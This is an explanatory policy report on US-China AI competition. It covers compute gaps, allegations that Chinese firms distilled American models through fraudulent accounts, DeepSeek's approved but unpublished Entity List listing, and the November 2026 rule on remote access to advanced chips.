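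The difference in compute looks much larger. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Nvidia's licensed chip sales to all of China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. The comparison is loose, since companies use the chips they buy for several years and Chinese companies also have Huawei's chips. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year, so a Chinese company would have to expand very quickly just to keep its present share of compute.

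In March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's data on large AI computing clusters, and China had 15 per cent. The data covered only a minority of the world's clusters and counted chips by location, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Stewart reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

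Taken at face value, those shares mean China has a fifth of America's compute. If American effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a fivefold gap amounts to a delay of about eight months, close to the six or seven months that Epoch AI found in cybersecurity. The two figures may match by coincidence, because national totals don't show how much compute any one company has. Chinese companies may also have shortened the delay by training on the outputs of American models.

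## Training on the outputs of American models

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. If a Chinese company distils an American model, its own training can look very cheap because an American company has already paid for part of the work, including the chips used to train the teacher. Chip export controls do not stop the teacher's text outputs from reaching China.

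If distillation from American models explains most of China's recent AI progress, DeepSeek's low costs are weaker evidence of efficient software than they seem, and Chinese developers would fall behind without access to those models. Blocking that access would not help Washington much if distillation explains only a little of the progress.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Users of a closed model can see its answers but not its parameters, so a distiller has to work from text. The simplest method is to send the teacher many problems, keep the good answers and train the student to predict them like any other text. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, which supplies the scores that reinforcement learning needs, or create new practice tasks.

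AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach was attractive because the American model has to answer a hard question only once, and the Chinese team can keep training on the answer.

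Developers everywhere use distillation, mostly to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its owner's wishes.

### The American allegations

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly tied to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to the House committee on China.

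Later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave figures. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
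| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and the use of software tools |

MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the traffic, and DeepSeek, the company Americans most often accuse of copying, for less than 1 per cent.

Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details make the accusation credible, but Anthropic competes with all three companies and published totals and descriptions rather than the underlying records.

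The US government took up the complaint in April, with a White House memo and a State Department cable to diplomats. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build Kimi K3, according to Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

In September, three US security agencies made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

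### Chinese replies and the law

The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. AsiaOne reports, however, that in private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific.

In the September 2025 revision of its R1 paper, DeepSeek said that V3 had learned from ordinary web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek denied deliberately adding such answers in the last stage of pre-training, but that denial doesn't cover post-training, when distillation is most useful.

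No American law bans distillation as such. OpenAI's terms of service restrict the use of its outputs to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission for such use, but breaking a contract isn't a crime. Copyright is little help because American law doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without a human author. Prosecutors have more grounds for a case when people use false identities to get the outputs. But the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, doubts that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets can deal with extraction on this scale.

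### Problems with the advisory's account of DeepSeek

The security agencies called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They listed 12 American models that DeepSeek had allegedly distilled to train V3 and R1. But at least eight of the 12, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used those eight only for later versions of its models, which the $5.6 million figure doesn't cover.

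The list does include GPT-4o, which was available in time. Yet V3 scored about four times as high as GPT-4o in competition mathematics. A developer can push a student model somewhat above its teacher by training it only on the teacher's correct answers, but a gap that wide must have another source. DeepSeek attributes it to distilling V3's mathematical reasoning from an early model in its R1 series.

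R1 is also hard to explain as a copy. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply collect the full reasoning. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, without any worked solutions, to teach its experimental R1-Zero model to reason.

On 22 July, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, for Kimi K3. Six weeks is long enough to collect Fable 5's answers and use them in post-training, but Moonshot must have done most of the training for K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, before Fable 5 was released.

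### How much distillation can explain

Experiments have found that distillation can transfer a particular skill quickly but is a poor way to supply missing knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the small models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of abilities that the training answers did not cover, the training closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. The models had learned ChatGPT's style more than its knowledge, and starting from a better base model helped more than collecting more answers.

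Reasoning has proved easier to transfer. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. The original Qwen model solved 27 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, the newly trained version 50 per cent, and the Google model 60 per cent. The competition has only 30 problems, so these scores are imprecise, but seven chip-hours is very little computing for such a gain. It was possible because Alibaba had already used far more computing to train Qwen.

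DeepSeek compared distillation directly with reinforcement learning in its R1 paper. It took another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared largely with R1:

| Model | Competition mathematics (% correct) | Graduate science (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen after its own reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 |
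| Qwen trained on R1's examples | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 |

The distilled model did much better than the one that had to find its own solutions, and it needed less compute. But it fell short of its teacher, especially in science, where factual knowledge matters more. DeepSeek concluded that advancing the frontier would still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

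The volumes that Anthropic reported fit this pattern. Suppose that each of the 16 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, which is probably generous:

16 million × 5,000 = 80 billion tokens

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens, 185 times as many. Distillation on that smaller scale could not have replaced pre-training for any of the three companies, but it is a lot of material for post-training. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are 16 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1.

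It would also have been very cheap. At $15 per million tokens, the list price for output from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 80 billion tokens cost $1.2 million. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost about $11,000. Adding such fees to the $5.6 million would hardly change it, so the agencies' objection makes sense only if "true cost" means what American companies spent on developing the teachers. (Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected, and only to its own models, so the real totals may be much higher.)

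People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The experiments and volumes support the second view for V3, whose savings came mostly from using a small part of the model at a time. The official may be closer to the truth about the coding agents of 2026, since MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated their queries on those skills. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a Just Security article that favours sanctions, acknowledged that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any one company. The September advisory added names and models, but no measurements of how much the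 models trained this way improved.

Distillation also keeps the student model dependent on its teacher. A Chinese company can copy only the models it can access, which excludes stronger ones that American companies have not released. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled abilities might not last as American companies got better at blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

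Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. This is only partly right, because the teacher model generates its answers on American chips, and training on 80 billion tokens would take a model of V3's size only about half a per cent of its pre-training compute. Chips matter more for building a base model good enough to benefit from distillation, and for any reinforcement learning that follows. Supporters of a House bill on distillation, such as FDD Action (2026), instead call the practice a loophole in the controls.

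### Keeping distillers out

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Would-be users get around this by going through resellers, which hold accounts elsewhere and forward their requests. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. If Anthropic closed one account, the network could replace it with another.

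Identity checks make new accounts harder to open. Anthropic has tightened them for students, security researchers and start-ups, the groups that distillers most often impersonated. If American companies applied stricter checks to everyone, they would lose legitimate customers and still not catch a reseller with genuine documents.

AI companies also look for suspicious patterns of use, because each request may look ordinary on its own. Tens of thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill, sent from coordinated accounts, are a strong sign of distillation. Kyle Chan of Brookings compared the search to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (Associated Press, 2026). Companies could find more cases by sharing information, but Just Security reports that antitrust concerns have limited what they share.

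AI companies can also make their models' answers less useful for training. In October, Anthropic stopped users from altering the record of a conversation, which made its models' reasoning harder to extract, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The security agencies suggested subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. But if a company suspects the wrong customer, that customer unknowingly pays for worse answers.

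### Proposals to put distillers on the Entity List

The most direct proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in amended form by 43 votes to 0 in April. As introduced, the bill would work as follows:

1. Within 180 days, the State Department and other agencies would determine which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied the fraudulent accounts.
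2. The State Department would publish the names of the attackers.
3. Within 210 days, the End-User Review Committee would vote on whether to add offenders, and companies they own by at least half, to the Entity List.
4. The president could also freeze offenders' assets within American reach.

The third step would force the committee to vote but would not make a listing easier, because the committee can already list such companies by majority vote. The required vote also covers only attacks that take place after the agencies finish their assessment. If they took the full 180 days, the committee would be voting on at most 30 days of new activity, and the campaigns of 2024 to 2026 would not count.

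The bill also defines an attack broadly. Training a model on another model's outputs counts if it breaches the owner's terms, even if the user gave a real name and evaded no controls. American companies could therefore change what counts as an attack by rewriting their terms.

A listing is poorly suited to stopping distillation. The EAR cover exports, but when Claude answers a question, the model stays on its provider's servers and the user receives only text. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not in itself an export, and answering a query has not usually counted as one either. An answer containing unpublished technical details of a controlled product might need a licence, but distillers mostly want ordinary code and worked solutions.

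A licence requirement also depends on suppliers recognising the listed company, and the false accounts prevent this. If the security agencies are right, Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026 despite being on the Entity List.

Listing could still punish a company by cutting off other supplies. Just Security's article recommends it as a first step, arguing that Chinese developers gain a lot from distillation and currently risk little. Alibaba would lose its American approval to buy H200s, but listing would not add to the restrictions on Zhipu, which is already on the list. By mid-October Commerce had not listed any company over distillation, according to Zhou.

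Asset-freezing sanctions would fit the conduct better than the Entity List, because they can forbid Americans to provide services as well as goods. They would also create problems for American companies that host Chinese open-weight models or have built products on them. Neither measure would remove the capabilities that distilled models have already gained. Once a distilled model's weights are public, other Chinese developers can train on its outputs without querying an American company's model.

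## DeepSeek's approved but unpublished listing

Besides the American complaints about distillation, US officials accuse DeepSeek of helping the Chinese military and trying to get round the chip controls. In 2025 the End-User Review Committee approved adding the company to the Entity List, but BIS had still not published the entry by early December 2026. An unpublished entry has no legal force, so American companies can still sell DeepSeek anything they could sell to another civilian customer in China.

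### What officials allege and what they have shown

In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published in April 2025, lawmakers from both parties on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security. They stated as fact that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, and that it alters its answers to suit party propaganda. With less certainty, they wrote that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models, and that the company appeared to use Nvidia chips that are now restricted.

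*Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), a press release from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, reported that DeepSeek may have obtained 60,000 chips by evading the controls. Owning restricted chips is weak evidence of evasion by itself, because DeepSeek could legally buy H800s and H20s before Washington restricted them.

The lawmakers also used corporate filings to link DeepSeek and High-Flyer to state-connected hardware distributors and to Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). Such links are common among large Chinese technology companies and don't show that DeepSeek did any military work.

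A senior State Department official made that claim anonymously two months later in a Reuters interview, which NDTV carried as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official said that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. The official also said that the company had provided technology services to the army's research institutions and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and the defence industry. Reuters could not verify the records.

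Even if the count is right, it doesn't establish that DeepSeek helped the military, because anyone can download its models. A military hospital can buy a server with R1 installed without DeepSeek knowing. The official said that DeepSeek's support went beyond open-source access, but published no contract or other document showing this. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, described procurement records showing that Chinese military units had begun to use DeepSeek's models. These records are better evidence of military use, but they don't establish that DeepSeek helped.

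The official also said that DeepSeek had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted chips, but wouldn't say whether it had succeeded. Three people told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s acquired after the export ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 Alexandr Wang had estimated. Nvidia disputed this. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case that local media linked to chips bound for DeepSeek.

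DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its chips or its handling of user data. The legal standard for a listing is low enough that officials could meet it with evidence that would not convince an outsider. They may also have classified evidence. If BIS publishes the entry, its notice may not give enough evidence to judge the listing, since its notice on Zhipu gave no example of a military project.

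### Why BIS has held the entry back

Reuters revealed the committee's approval in June 2026, in a story Malay Mail published as *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*. BIS was withholding entries for DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. At least 75 of the Chinese companies awaiting listing worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. People familiar with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing.

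The accounts of the approvals and Kessler's motive come from anonymous sources, but anyone can check the gap in the published list. BIS had added no entities since October 2025, the longest pause in more than a decade, according to Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. BIS did not explain the pause to Reuters but said it used many enforcement tools every day, including the Entity List.

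Kessler had reason to be cautious, because China dominates the supply of rare earths, which American carmakers, chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In October 2025, days after BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, China widened its export controls on rare earths. The two governments suspended both measures in the truce that followed. The harm to American industry from another round of Chinese controls could outweigh the benefit of listing DeepSeek.

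Luck thought the pause was probably letting American technology reach adversaries. He compared the list to whack-a-mole, in which "you've got to keep whacking the moles", because sanctioned buyers reappear under new names. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said the pause showed that trade policy was overshadowing a critical national security tool.

Their argument is stronger for the obscure companies in the queue than for DeepSeek. Some had allegedly supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland in September 2025, and dozens had allegedly sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. An American parts supplier may not know what such a customer does until BIS names it, but every supplier has heard of DeepSeek.

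China's foreign ministry objects to the Entity List itself. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, accused Washington of overstretching national security and abusing export controls to contain Chinese companies in response to the Reuters story, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). Hu Qimu, a Chinese academic, told the state-run newspaper that the delay, if true, was a "positive signal", and argued that listings push Chinese companies to develop their own technology. DeepSeek's work with Huawei fits that argument, but the chip controls gave DeepSeek a reason to look for Chinese chips even without a listing.

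The administration has still taken other measures against Chinese AI companies. It put Alibaba and Baidu on the Pentagon's 1260H list less than two weeks before the Reuters story. In October it published a Homeland Security order for federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order is dated 24 July, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Both measures limit government purchases, whereas listing DeepSeek would limit what American companies can sell to it.

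BIS resumed adding companies to the Entity List in November. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) lists the seven additions, which are in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand and do not include DeepSeek.

### What publication would change

BIS would probably give DeepSeek the usual terms for a Chinese AI company, including a presumption of denial. It is less clear whether the entry would carry footnote 4, which extends the restrictions to many foreign-made goods. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's entry carries the footnote, but Zhipu's does not. The table is based on the assumption that DeepSeek's would not.

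| Item | Subject to the EAR? | Does DeepSeek's supplier need a licence now? | What a listing would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Yes | Yes, as for every buyer in China | No more case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 |
| Ordinary servers and processors | Yes if American-made, often not if foreign-made | Usually not | American-made ones would need a licence |
| Commercial software | Usually | Usually not | New copies would need a licence |
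| Support and updates | Yes for software updates and unpublished technical help | Usually not | Both would need a licence |
| Open-source code | No, once published | No | Nothing |
| American cloud accounts | Usually not, because the hardware stays with the provider | Sometimes, under a rule of November 2026 | Little in law, probably a lot in practice |
| Work with American researchers | Only if it involves unpublished technology | Usually not | Sharing unpublished technology would need a licence |

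Other rules can still require a licence, depending on what the buyer does. Suppliers need one for many ordinary computer products if they know that the buyer is a Chinese military user or that the parts will go into a supercomputer in China. A supplier that believes the State Department's allegations might therefore need a licence today.

A listing would exclude DeepSeek from the H200 exception, but this would matter little while Beijing restricts imports. It would not affect the advanced chips DeepSeek already owns and would probably have little effect on its supply from Huawei. BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips were probably made in breach of American export rules and that using them could also be a violation, but DeepSeek has kept using them.

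On paper, the biggest new restriction would be on **ordinary servers and processors**. Intel and AMD can sell general-purpose processors to DeepSeek today without a licence in most cases, but they would need one after a listing. The cluster that trained V3 had 2,048 H800s, eight to a server, which makes 256 servers. With the usual two general-purpose processors in each, it needed 512.

DeepSeek could still get them in other ways. For China, controlled American parts can usually make up 25 per cent of a foreign-made server's value before the EAR applies, and only parts that need a licence for China count towards that limit. Ordinary processors don't need one, so a server built around them in Taiwan could remain outside the EAR even if the buyer is on the Entity List. Footnote 4 would close much of this gap, but it would still be hard to stop a distributor from quietly passing on a few hundred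 common processors.

Letting DeepSeek download commercial software is an export, just as posting it a disc is. Software counts as published, and so falls outside the EAR, only if the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. CUDA, the Nvidia software that programmers use to run calculations on its chips, is free to download, but Nvidia limits redistribution, so supplying new versions to DeepSeek might need a licence. DeepSeek could keep using the copies it has, but they would become less useful as newer tools stopped supporting them.

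**Support and updates.** There is some evidence that DeepSeek could lose useful technical help from Nvidia if it is listed. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), wrote to Commerce that Nvidia's records showed extensive technical help to DeepSeek, which he argued had let it get near-frontier performance out of H800s. Nvidia had broken no rule by helping an unlisted civilian customer. After a listing, its engineers would need a licence to send DeepSeek unpublished advice on tuning software for a chip.

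In his letter, Moolenaar probably overstates how much Nvidia contributed. He quotes internal Nvidia reporting that V3 took only 2.788 million chip-hours to train, but the quoted sentence appears word for word in the abstract of DeepSeek's public paper on V3. Nvidia's staff may just have been repeating DeepSeek's own account.

DeepSeek could still download PyTorch, the American-developed open-source toolkit that most AI researchers use, and publish its own code on American sites. An American engineer could even fix a bug for DeepSeek, provided the fix went into the public version of the program.

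**Cloud accounts.** Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese companies could legally use restricted Nvidia chips in foreign data centres unless they were on a US trade blacklist. That exception is less clear in the EAR, because BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing power is not in itself an export. Any software that a listed company downloads from the cloud to its own machines would still need a licence. The November 2026 rule restricts large-scale rental of advanced chips by Chinese companies whether or not they are listed, so a listing matters less than it did. I would still expect American cloud companies to close DeepSeek's accounts if it were listed, since the revenue would hardly justify the legal risk.

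An American professor could still write a paper with DeepSeek's engineers if both sides intended to publish everything, but would need a licence to send them unpublished code or chip designs. Universities may not distinguish between the two, as when MIT put its joint project with SenseTime under review.

Overall, publication would add least where DeepSeek is already short, in advanced chips, and most in things it can probably replace.

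### American companies that run DeepSeek's models

Microsoft and Amazon have offered DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud customers since January 2025. A listing would probably leave this business alone, for a reason that is easiest to see by following the transaction:

1. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights on a public site.
2. The American cloud company downloads them to its own servers.
3. A customer sends a question to those servers and receives an answer.

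DeepSeek supplies something in the first step and receives nothing in the other two. It isn't a purchaser, intermediary, recipient or final user of any American product, so the Entity List doesn't require a BIS license for any of the three steps. Published weights aren't subject to the EAR either, so the cloud company could also offer the model to customers in Germany or Japan.

Zhipu is a precedent, since Americans have kept downloading its models since it was listed. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) complained about such use in November, noting that the government's standards institute, NIST, had identified a Zhipu model as the best open-weight model yet at cyberattacks. They investigated three American users of Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*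 (2026), which reviewed parts of the committees' report, found no allegation in those parts that any of the three had broken the law.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), neither company has paid a Chinese developer or has a commercial agreement with one. A listing would therefore have no commercial relationship to interrupt.

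A host could still break the rules by sending something back. If a cloud company rewrote DeepSeek's software to run faster and privately gave DeepSeek the improved version, it would be exporting software to a listed company. Sending DeepSeek unpublished technical details in a bug report would also be an export. This risk will grow if hosts and developers work together more closely. The House committees found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Technical cooperation under such an agreement might include an export, though paying the licence fee would not be one.

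Officials who want Americans to stop using DeepSeek's models therefore need other laws. Moolenaar asked Commerce to use its powers over foreign information technology to propose rules on Chinese models. He cited a test by the security company CrowdStrike, which ran R1 on its own computer. When prompts mentioned subjects that Beijing probably considers sensitive, R1 became up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws. CrowdStrike couldn't determine why. Running a model in America keeps the user's data away from DeepSeek but doesn't remove such flaws.

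The Homeland Security order already covers federal civilian agencies' use of other companies' products built on DeepSeek. The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure might discourage some companies from using these models, but switching takes time. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system.

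### Effects beyond the licence requirement

Suppliers often avoid listed companies even when the law would allow a sale. Nvidia told Reuters in 2025 that it did not support parties on "the U.S. entity lists", which suggests it would stop all support for DeepSeek if it were listed, even where the law allowed it. The New York Fed found in its study that suppliers can become cautious about unlisted Chinese customers too.

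Foreign partners would also have to be careful. A Singaporean distributor needs a US licence to send a listed company an American server, even from stock it already holds in Singapore. If it ships the server without a licence, BIS can list the distributor too. An overseas business that only pays to use DeepSeek's models doesn't run that risk. But it might still prefer another supplier once Washington has formally accused DeepSeek of helping the Chinese military, particularly if it sells to the American government.

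Some of this harm has probably happened already, because the allegations and the committee's approval are public. The publicity has not scared off investors, judging by DeepSeek's fundraising four months after the Reuters story. A published entry would settle any doubts cautious suppliers still have, but it would no longer come as a surprise. By early December, DeepSeek had had more than five months to stockpile whatever servers, processors and software it expected to lose access to.

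## Renting chips abroad and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without importing them by renting them in a foreign data centre, logging in over the internet and downloading the finished model. At the $2 per chip per hour that DeepSeek assumed, renting the chips for V3's pre-training would have cost $5.3 million. American export law mostly allowed such deals until November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for the larger ones.

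### Why renting was lawful

The EAR regulate the movement of goods, software and technology. In January 2009 BIS advised that they do not cover the sale of computing capacity over a network, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 client alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS also took the view that letting a foreign customer run a program on an American server was not an export, provided the customer couldn't download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

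BIS gave this advice years before anyone trained a large language model. When it began to control AI chips in 2022, it regulated the hardware and left the advice in place. By late 2023, ByteDance could not freely buy H100s even for its own building in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them all to ByteDance.

In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew a customer would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training remained lawful.

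### Attempts to close the gap

Commerce's first step, in January 2024, was to propose that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks. Commerce could then have restricted accounts held by particular people or by customers in particular countries. Biden left office before the department finished the rule, and Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

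The January 2026 Federal Register rule on H200 sales brought back customer checks, but only for chips that BIS has licensed for China, so the checks did not cover data centres in Malaysia or Japan.

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and given BIS a say over foreign data centres and their customers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

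Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, after an earlier version passed the House in 2024 and died in the Senate. The bill would let Commerce control remote access to sensitive items as it already controls exports. Lawler argued that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions on physical chips (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by early December. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), listed it among the legislation still to come.

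The administration then acted without waiting for the Senate. Commerce was under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, and a remote access rule could help the department answer its critics, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*.

### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public comments on it, with comments due by 19 January 2027. Commerce used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the notice and comment that usually come first, as Johnson (2026) explained in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

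News reports often describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, works less directly. It requires a licence to supply the chips if they are going to a data centre that will rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. A supplier of advanced chips has to check three things:

1. **The customer's headquarters.** The provision covers companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese, because the test looks to the ultimate parent.
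2. **The amount of computing.** The supplier needs a licence if these companies will get access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, the chip measure that BIS uses in its other controls.
3. **What the supplier knows.** The requirement applies if the supplier has "knowledge" of the planned use, in the EAR's broad sense of the word. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who their customers are and who owns them.

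BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial for Blackwell chips bound for China, so a Chinese company could in theory get permission to use B200s in Osaka that it would almost certainly not be allowed to import.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide. Data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so a company can't avoid the threshold just by spreading its chips over several buildings.

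The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers. Suppose a Japanese operator buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese clients and a year later wants to rent them to Alibaba. The EAR treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the chips stay where they are, so the operator needs a licence first. It needs one even if the chips are in a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance for foreign goods with a small share of American parts does not apply.

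Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue doing so. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The operator must use the computing only for that purpose and report on its use, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Compliance could be hard to check, since the same chips can also train language models.

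A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS thinks the risk of chips being diverted elsewhere is higher than normal in these countries, and the commerce secretary can add others. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed, as Stan (2026) noted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption covers only this licence requirement, so an American cloud company in Singapore is still subject to the limit on renting to Chinese customers.

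For new shipments of H100s, the two requirements combine like this:

| Data centre | Customers | Does the supplier need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian companies only | Yes, because of the country |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | A Chinese company renting 500 H100s | No |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | A Chinese company renting 2,000 H100s | Yes, because of the use |
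| American-owned, in Singapore | Singaporean companies only | No, but monthly reports are due |
| American-owned, in Singapore | A Chinese company renting 2,000 H100s | Yes, because of the use |
| American-owned, in Virginia | A Chinese company renting 2,000 H100s | Not under this rule |

### Data centres inside the United States

The rule doesn't cover the case in the last row, even though it refers to data centres "wherever located", because section 744.24 applies only to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. An export leaves the United States, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. When Nvidia delivers chips to a cloud company in Virginia, none of these happens, and renting the chips to a Chinese customer afterwards doesn't change that.

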